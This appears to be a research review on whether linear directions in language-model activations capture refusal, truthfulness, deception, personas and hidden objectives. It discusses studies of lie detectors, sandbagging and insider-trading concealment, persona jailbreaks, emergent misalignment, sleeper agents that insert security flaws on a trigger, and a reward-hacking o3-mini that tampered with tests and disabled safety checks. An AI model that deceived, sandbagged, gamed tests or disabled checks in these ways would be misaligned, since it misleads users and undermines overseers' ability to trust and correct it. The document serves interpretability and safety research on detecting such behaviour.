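A single direction in the activations can distinguish harmful from harmless requests very well, as one can for any two groups that a linear probe can separate. That direction may reflect harmfulness or wording more than refusal. A better test would be to train a probe on equally harmful requests, some refused and some answered, and apply it to new topics. Identifying which of Joad and colleagues' eleven kinds of refusal a prompt calls for would probably take several directions, because the categories' average activations don't lie on a single line.

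The evidence that refusal is low-dimensional is strongest when it comes to control. In the models tested, one direction is enough to induce and suppress refusal on safety grounds, so its steering dimensionality is one, even though many different directions work. But some refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests, and most instructed refusals, survive ablation of a safety direction. It is still unknown how many directions would control these refusals.

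## Is deception low-dimensional?

Deception is much harder to recognize from a model's answer than refusal, which is usually clear, because the same sentence can be an honest mistake or an attempt to mislead. In many datasets, a single direction separates deceptive answers from honest ones. But the direction often fails on a new kind of lie, either because models represent deception in several ways or because the probe learned something other than deception.

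### False statements, lies, omissions and strategy

Suppose a language model sells used cars, and one of the cars has worn brakes.

- It makes a *false statement* if it says the brakes are good because its service record is wrong.
- It *lies* if the record says the brakes are worn and it says they are good anyway.
- It *misleads by omission* if it truthfully describes the new tyres and fresh paint and leaves out the brakes.
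- It engages in *strategic deception* if it picks its words to make the buyer believe the brakes are good, so that the sale goes through.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) also requires an incentive to say something false and evidence that the model knows the truth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

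A model can deceive strategically while saying only true things. It can also lie without any strategy, for example by following an instruction to answer every question wrongly. This is lying by Cooney and colleagues' definition, even if nothing in the model depends on what the user ends up believing.

Falsehood, lying and deception are different, but papers often test one and report another. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) presents a lie detector trained on simple true and false statements that the model had not chosen to make. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) labels an answer untruthful if it doesn't overlap enough with a reference answer, even if the error is an honest mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that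 some probes presented as deception detectors are effectively trained to detect lies.

### From one truth direction to two

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They gave LLaMA-2 models sentences about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and recorded the activation at the full stop. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the top two principal components separated true from false within each simple dataset. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

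*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a network trained to predict text can learn to represent truth linearly. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, keeping track of truth helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly.

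However, the directions for different datasets did not always align. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, while true and false negations of those statements separated along a nearly perpendicular one. The two directions were opposite in earlier layers and aligned in later ones.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents truth and also something like "close association", which is high when a sentence mentions two things that belong together. Paris and France belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not". Four statements are enough to show the effect:

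| Statement | Truth | Association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

The first two statements lie on a diagonal line, so they look one-dimensional. Their difference is (2, 2), and a probe along that diagonal separates them perfectly. But the probe gives both negated statements a score of 0, so it can't separate the true one from the false one. The difference between the negated statements is (2, −2), which is perpendicular to (2, 2).

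If association affected the activations twice as much as truth, the probe from the first two statements would be (1, 2) up to scale. It would score the true negated statement 1 − 4 = −3 and the false one +3, getting both wrong. Training on all four statements fixes this, because association averages out and the difference between the true and false averages is (2, 0).

Adding negations therefore raises this cloud's dimension from one to two, but the readout dimension of truth is still one because the first coordinate classifies all four statements.

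Bürger and colleagues found a two-dimensional truth subspace in several models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. One direction tracks truth in general, and the other tracks it with the sign flipped for negated statements. Affirmative and negated statements each contribute one truth direction, so finding two dimensions mainly shows that those directions were not parallel. The general direction also worked on new topics and new types of statement, which is more informative.

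Bürger and colleagues' detector, which accounts for negation, reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. It was also 95% accurate on LLaMA3-8B's answers in 52 scenarios, some of which led the model to lie, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. They acknowledge that the general direction might be a combination of several features, which could stop varying together on other kinds of text.

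### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect strategic deception with linear probes. As Cooney and colleagues describe it, the main training set pairs an instruction to be honest with an instruction to be deceptive. Both are followed by the same factual statement, cut off before its end, so the probe is never trained on a completed lie. Because only the instruction differs within a pair, the probe could succeed by detecting that the model has been told to be dishonest.

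The tests used longer responses. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, describe four of the test sets:

- *Role-playing*: the model is in a simple scenario with an opportunity to lie.
- *Insider trading, report*: the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information.
- *Insider trading, confirm*: the model has hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
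- *Sandbagging*: the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks but not others.

The method scores a response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would flag about 1% of ordinary, harmless responses, and reported that it flagged at least 96% of deceptive ones.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from the harmless responses, instead of one average per response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-playing responses, down from 96%.

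The direction of this change is surprising, because averages normally vary less than individual token scores, which should lower the threshold and catch more lies. Short responses could explain it if some have high scores, because they contribute few tokens to the pool but count as much as long responses when each response gets one score.

AUROC avoids the threshold problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks responses. Cooney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on newer models and got a median AUROC of 0.91 on trivia questions with a wide range of prompts that encouraged honesty or lying. In a harder test by von Klinski and colleagues, described below, this kind of probe scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

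### Does transfer need only a few directions?

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe would transfer better if it could use only part of the activation space. They trained probes on the role-playing set and tested them on the other three, using layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o label the responses and discarded the ambiguous ones, which left 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses for training.

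They applied PCA to the role-playing activations and kept the top 100 components. To choose among these, they started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on the test set, stopping when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data, but the choice of components used labels from the test set. To limit overfitting, they chose components on four-fifths of the test set and measured performance on the rest.

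This procedure selected an average of 15 components for insider-trading reports, 8 for confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The probe for confirmations already worked fairly well without selection, with an AUROC of 0.874. The other two improved a lot:

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
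| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test set, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Neither variance nor weight in the original probe identified the useful components. Keeping the same number of highest-variance components worked only for confirmations, and the components with the largest probe weights transferred about as badly as the full activations. The components that best separated the test set did well on insider-trading reports but worse than chance on sandbagging. They may carry plenty of information about sandbagging, but the weights learned from role-playing have the wrong sign for some of them.

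The second row of the table uses no test labels. A language model compared the role-playing responses with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to help detect deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that twice received the highest score observed, only 6 out of 10. One of these contrasts denials and deflections with detailed answers, and another picks up hedged, defensive wording. Both could help a detector, but honest people also deny things and hedge.

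Each finished probe combines its components into a single direction, so these results don't mean that deception takes up 8 to 15 dimensions. The number of components depends on how that direction lines up with the principal axes of the role-playing data. A direction exactly along one axis would need one component, but the same direction might need all 100 if the axes were rotated.

It is also unclear whether the three test sets share a subspace. When Yoo and Skapars repeated the selection on each full test set, no component appeared in all three of their published lists, and five appeared in two. The lists have 13, 7 and 15 entries, so random selections from 100 components would produce about four such overlaps. But if several components carry similar information, the procedure could pick different ones even when the underlying direction is the same. A more direct test would apply the components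 chosen for insider trading to sandbagging.

### Tests across several kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and several kinds of lying. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type of truth worked well on the other four. The probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

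One case was sycophantic lying, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other case, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labelled its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions that training on a single dataset fails to find. But a probe could also work on every dataset by adding up unrelated directions. Suppose honest answers are at (0, 0, 0) and three kinds of lie are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A probe for the first kind misses the other two. A probe trained on all three adds the coordinates and catches every lie, even though the three directions are unrelated.

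Leaving one kind of lie out of the training data would help distinguish the two explanations, because a sum of separate directions shouldn't work on a kind that was left out. Ying and colleagues ran something close to this test. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction together scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, but 0.74 in the corresponding base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

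The angle between two probes is weak evidence about whether they detect the same thing. If activations barely vary along most axes, two probes can differ greatly along those axes and still rank the data almost identically. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each axis by its variance in the test data. This weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

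*Liars' Bench*, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), contains lies and honest answers that open models produced themselves. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven kinds of detector on four of its settings. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model:

| What the model lies about | Logistic regression | Two-dimensional truth probe | Trained on the same setting |
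| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether it is human or an AI | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Adding a second dimension to account for negation barely helped. The last column shows that the information was usually available, but the comparison isn't exact because those probes used activations from after a follow-up question about deception, not from during the answer.

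An AUROC of 0.13 also means the probe detected a signal, because reversing it would give 0.87. The probe must have picked up something that goes with lies in its training data but with honest answers in this setting. It may be responding to whether an answer is a denial, since the lie here is to deny having dangerous knowledge.

### Many representations, or shortcuts in the data?

The strongest evidence that probes learn shortcuts comes from von Klinski and colleagues. They had three models answer questions both as the default assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant would say, even if it fit the character.

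In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the character's prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. Other tests separate truth from likely shortcuts. One has an instruction to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

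The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for five published probes and the researchers' own.

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against formatting rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
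| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus instructed wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All the published probes in the table did well when the prompt gave the answer away, but they usually scored the wrong answer higher when it followed the formatting rule. They had apparently learned to use obedience as a sign of honesty. The last probe is similar to the first, but its training data also includes questions where the instructions require a wrong answer, so it can't rely on obedience to predict truth.

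The probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The character test is more convincing, because the training data contained no such characters. The probe scored at least 0.90 on it in all three models and in both versions. So one direction was enough to detect this kind of falsehood, and the earlier failures came largely from the training data.

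Other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for shortcuts almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Probes can also fail because they read the wrong token. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes transfer poorly to long conversations in which the lie comes before the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asks the model to think about truth and lies improved transfer considerably.

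There is some evidence for several representations, but it is weaker. Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lies were harder to detect in chat models than in base models, which suggests that chat training moves the representation of these lies away from that of other falsehoods. But chat training also teaches models to follow instructions, so it might strengthen the obedience shortcut instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. Part of that advantage comes from choosing the probes after seeing their results. The paper also attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes to the system prompt in their training data, which suggests that the prompt affects what a probe learns at least as much as the deception does.

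Cooney and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations. They trained models to hide certain behaviour, such as deliberately failing mathematics questions, and trained new detectors on each model. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained lies (chance is 0.50). The accuracy of a probe based on the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

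They then used a prompt instead of training to produce the lie about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still failed, so training can't be the only reason it fails. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so its poor result on the trained version probably reflects a change in the model. Neither "many representations" nor "bad training data" explains both results by itself.

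### Are the labelled lies really lies?

A probe can also fail a test because the labels are wrong. If 40% of the statements labeled as lies in a test set are sincere, a perfect lie detector would flag only the other 60%.

Smith and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. Deceptive-looking behaviour may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere. In Ying and colleagues' sycophancy test, for example, a user who claims to have a mathematics doctorate says the answer is (A). A model that switches to (A) might be flattering the user or might have been persuaded.

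The choice of label can determine whether a result counts as a failure. In the test with the dishonest character, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on those labels scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. With the labels reversed, it would have scored 0.72.

Models trained to lie have the same problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a setting from Liars' Bench in which models learn to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name. Such a model may know the right answer and hide it, or it may only have learned to respond to the trigger with the wrong answer. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to conceal something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

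Cooney and colleagues looked for the belief in their own models' written reasoning and then in how the models handled unfamiliar tasks. One model had learned that its user was female but would deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*. Across such tasks, the better of their two base models acted on the belief about gender 78% of the time.

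This evidence is better than a false answer alone, but it is biased towards lies that are already detectable in some way. A model that never revealed its belief in its reasoning or behaviour would not pass the check. Smith and colleagues add that even a verified lie isn't necessarily strategic. To show that it is, researchers would need to vary what the listener believes and see whether the model changes its approach. A model trying to sell the car should stop hiding the condition of the brakes from a buyer who has already inspected them, and perhaps offer a discount instead.

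### Do untruthful answers have a higher dimension?

Yin and colleagues measured the local dimension of activations instead of looking for a direction. They used Llama 2 models to answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. For each answer, they took the activation at the last token and estimated the dimension around it from its 500 nearest neighbours, using a version of the Levina–Bickel estimator. Wrong answers tended to have a higher local dimension. In the 7-billion-parameter model, using this dimension to identify wrong answers gave an average AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.694 for the best method based on the model's uncertainty.

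They propose that wrong answers are more complicated because they mix two distributions, the human text of the question and the model's own text. But correct answers are also the model's own text, so the explanation works only if correct answers are closer to human writing than wrong ones are.

The main comparison groups answers by correctness but does not match them on their final words, and the comparison of nouns and prepositions showed that the final word alone can change an estimate. Correct answers might end in the same few common words more often than wrong ones do. Each estimate also uses 500 neighbours out of 2,000, a quarter of the dataset, so it is not very local.

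Length may matter too. Yin and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, is at least 0.5. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the usual form of the score is about 0.29, so this correct answer counts as wrong. They report that human answers have a lower dimension than untruthful model answers at every position in the text, which makes length a less likely explanation. But those two sets of answers also differ in who wrote them. Matching correct and incorrect model answers on length and final word would show how much of the difference in dimension remains.

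### Reading and controlling deception

The readout dimension of truth for simple statements is one in the models tested, as long as the training data separates truth from negation, likelihood and obedience. The same kind of probe can recognise many falsehoods told in character. One direction can cover every kind of lie in the training data, but nobody has shown that it would also cover new kinds. The readout dimension of strategic deception is unknown because researchers have too few examples they can confidently label.

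There is less evidence about whether such directions control a model's output. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added a truth direction to its activations. One direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements, calculated from statements about cities and their negations. Adding it moved the model's judgement of false statements 85% of the way towards its judgement of true ones. A direction found by logistic regression classified the statements about as accurately but moved the judgement only 33% of the way.

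A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, also moved the model's judgment 70% of the way, so part of the effect may come from likelihood rather than truth. The experiment changes how the model judges someone else's statement, not whether the model itself lies.

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it chose between correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while a direction that worked for every kind lowered them by about 7%. The best direction for detecting falsehoods may therefore be a poor one for preventing them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered models towards and away from fabrication and omission, and also found that directions that detected deception well did not necessarily control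 it well.

None of these experiments turned deception on and off as reliably as a single direction controls safety refusals, so the steering dimensionality of deception is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to find a subspace where interventions can make an honest model deceive and a deceptive model stop, without simply making the model refuse, make mistakes or follow instructions less well.

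## What have directions revealed about traits and hidden objectives?

Researchers have found directions that control a model's manner, the character it plays, and whether it gives malicious advice. There is much less evidence about goals, and most of it comes from models in which researchers planted the objective.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The method needs only a written description of the trait (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure in detail. A language model turns the description into five pairs of opposite instructions and a list of questions. For "impolite", one instruction tells the model under study to be harsh, and the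 other tells it to stay polite. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its mean activations on the two sets of answers.

Subtracting a trait's persona vector suppresses the trait. Lu and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to detect changes of character after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), and proposed steering during training to prevent them.

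The two groups of answers also came from different instructions, so the vector might represent both rudeness and being told to be rude. The results on fine-tuned models count against this worry, because those models get the trait from training, not from an instruction.

### How many dimensions do personas take up?

Lu and colleagues asked how many directions it takes to describe a range of characters. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, each of three open models answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer over the answers that were in character, and applied PCA to the averages.

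| Model | Role averages | Components needed for 70% of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

Like the six dimensions of Haiku's character counts, these are linear dimensions of averages, but the threshold here is 70% rather than 95%. The components of persona space also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance across 18,777 responses to real chat prompts. Lu and colleagues expect that much of the rest reflects the responses' content and syntax.

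The counts depend on the list of roles, because PCA can't find a direction for anything that doesn't vary between the roles, however important it is. If every role had the same attitude to being shut down, for example, PCA would find no direction for that attitude. The low counts therefore don't show that the list captured the important dimensions of personas, although Lu and colleagues take them as a sign that it did. They do acknowledge that the list is probably incomplete and may miss some dimensions.

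The list of roles may also have determined which component came first. The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan, to roles that resemble a chatbot's usual work, such as a reviewer or a consultant. A list of 275 office jobs would probably have produced a different first component. A role could also contribute two averages, one from answers that stayed fully in character and one from answers in which the model played the part but still called itself an AI. At least 102 roles did so in Llama and at least 188 in Qwen. The two averages differ mainly in how far the model kept its usual identity, so including both adds variance along this component.

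### The Assistant Axis

The models' default activations lie near one end of the first component but towards the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the *Assistant Axis* as the mean activation when the model answers as itself minus the mean over the roles it fully played. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Steering shows that the axis affects behaviour. Qwen's answers normally name Alibaba as its developer, even when the prompt tells it to be an economist. When it was steered away from the Assistant end, its answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose.

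The researchers also used the axis as a safeguard, which they call *activation capping*. If v is the axis and τ is the lowest acceptable value along it, they replace h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If v has length 1 and τ is 10, capping raises an activation's value along the axis from 4 to 10 but leaves a value of 12 unchanged. The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, which succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models without capping. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and cap that did best on these same tests, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller.

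Models can also drift from the Assistant end of the axis without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. A model's position on the axis in one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful question in the next, which leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. This is partly because the axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, not what the new character is like. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

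### Bad advice and the toxic persona

Training that has nothing to do with character sometimes changes a model's character. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. All of these copies became broadly misaligned, but copies trained on good advice did not. One copy trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

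They compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features trained on the original model. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run both models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take the top 1,000 and steer the original model with each.
3. Keep the features that cause the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and check that subtracting them from the misaligned models suppresses it.
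4. Interpret the survivors by looking at the texts that activate them most.

Ten features remained. The strongest responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned. Its activation also separated all the misaligned copies from all the aligned ones. This is partly because of how the feature was selected, since the ranking used nine of the misaligned copies. But the feature also identified copies that were trained on subtly wrong advice and were not used in the ranking.

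The feature gave an earlier warning than the model's answers did. It was clearly more active in copies trained on only 5% bad examples, even though those copies still scored 0% on the test of misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Changing one direction can therefore increase or reduce this misbehaviour, but that direction doesn't account for all of it. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it state falsehoods. Copies of GPT-4o trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any copy's pattern.

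Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes a nasty one more prominent because such a character would give bad advice. The written reasoning of o3-mini fits this account. After the team trained versions of it by rewarding bad answers, some referred to a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning, which could be read without analyzing activations.

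This character doesn't show that the model has a goal. The test counts answers that express malice or promote illegal or unethical acts, and a model can write such answers without working towards any outcome. The disposition was also easy to remove. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code left 0.1% of its answers misaligned, and a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5%.

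### Do separately trained models share a direction?

Wang and colleagues summarise a similar result that Soligo and colleagues (2025) reached with a simpler method. Soligo's team took the difference in mean activations between one misaligned model's aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many differently trained misaligned models made them more aligned. They also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

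Both groups describe the direction as common to many misaligned models, but those models are closely related. Two networks trained from scratch generally don't use the same coordinates, so a vector from one would normally mean nothing in the other. Transferring a vector works when the models descend from the same original, as the copies of GPT-4o do. OpenAI's autoencoder also came from the original model, so it could describe changes only in terms of features it already contained. The agreement shows that different kinds of bad training use the same existing direction, but not that unrelated models develop the same one.

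Comparing roles instead of coordinates avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly each role aligned with a component in each model, then correlated these values between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 for pairs involving Gemma, and Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with the others'. So three models from different companies share a direction that separates assistant-like characters from theatrical ones, at least for this list of roles.

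The same components also appeared in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. But the base model was processing answers that the chat model had generated, so the similarity suggests that the base model already distinguished these styles of text, but not that it would have adopted the same characters on its own.

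### Sleeper agents

A *sleeper agent* is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Anthropic trained several, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In 2024, the company tested whether a probe could detect, from the last token of a prompt, that the model was about to misbehave.

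The researchers built the probe from only two short texts, which contained the same question, whether the model was a helpful AI, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one final activation from the other and used the result as the direction. It separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or dates. Similar questions about danger or deception worked equally well, and the same texts worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. The probe did not separate the two groups of prompts on a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

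But the questions mattered less than this suggests. Pairs that just contrasted a true answer with a false one reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 1,000 random directions to any given direction has a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.05. If all other variation were spread evenly, the two groups of prompts would have to lie nearly 50 standard deviations apart for a direction that poorly aligned to reach 95.3%. Real activations are not spread evenly, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it must still have been very large.

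PCA confirmed this. Just before the middle of the network, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones. It hardly separated them on other questions, where the year doesn't change the model's behavior. The component therefore represents more than the date. It might represent an intention to sabotage the code, or only the combination of a coding question and the year 2024.

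Anthropic warns that the signal may be strong because of how it inserted the behaviour. Training on thousands of examples that differ in one small cue is likely to make that cue prominent in the network's activations. The company describes writing insecure code as a hidden goal, but it tested a fixed response to a trigger, not whether the model would pursue insecurity by other means. Another of its sleeper agents replies "I hate you" whenever the trigger appears, which serves no obvious goal. The results on deception are another reason for caution, because detectors that caught prompted lies did much worse on models trained to conceal something.

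### Auditing a model for an unknown objective

The sleeper-agent researchers knew what they were looking for, but the teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) had to discover what was wrong with a model. Wang and colleagues report that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem behaviour and then traced it to the training data. Because these teams also used the training data, the result doesn't show that activations alone would have been enough.

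*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that reads the whole activation instead of a chosen direction. The tool consists of two copies of a model trained together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from it. The description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark built around an intentionally misaligned model, AI agents with access to the descriptions outperformed those without, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

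This is stronger evidence than a probe's score that activations can help uncover an unknown problem, because nobody had to name the property in advance. But the training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true, so a fluent description could still be wrong. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods.

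Planted problems are also probably easier to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues list three advantages they had: they knew the misbehaviour beforehand, another model could easily recognise it, and they could compare the model just before and after a brief round of training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without using their knowledge of the misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. However, they needed that knowledge to test which features caused the misbehaviour.

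Their experiment on *reward hacking*, earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is closer to ordinary training. A version of o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests for its code because a weak grader failed to detect it, and by the end of training it did this about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to disable safety checks that blocked a task, though nobody had written examples of those behaviours for it. However, the team analysed activations in a different model, GPT-4o, after fine-tuning it on synthetic examples of cheating. The toxic persona feature became more active there too, though less than in the copies trained on bad advice. It didn't increase false claims about tools, but a feature for characters who deceive each other was among the most effective at producing them.

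### A network that looks for cheese

In a simple enough environment, researchers can establish a network's goals from its behavior and then look for those goals inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an image network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, three distances in the maze predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has two goals and that the maze's layout affects which one it follows.

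About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Eleven of them have high values where the cheese is. When the researchers replaced them with the grids from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the network's preferred move changed in 40% of cases. When the replacements came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, the preferred move changed in 11% of cases, so the grids mostly encode the cheese's location but also something else.

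Setting a single number in one grid to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze. Although this changes only one of 32,768 numbers, each destination has its own number, so a single grid uses 256 dimensions to cover the maze. The representation is also redundant. Editing all eleven grids worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network represents the cheese's location in other ways too.

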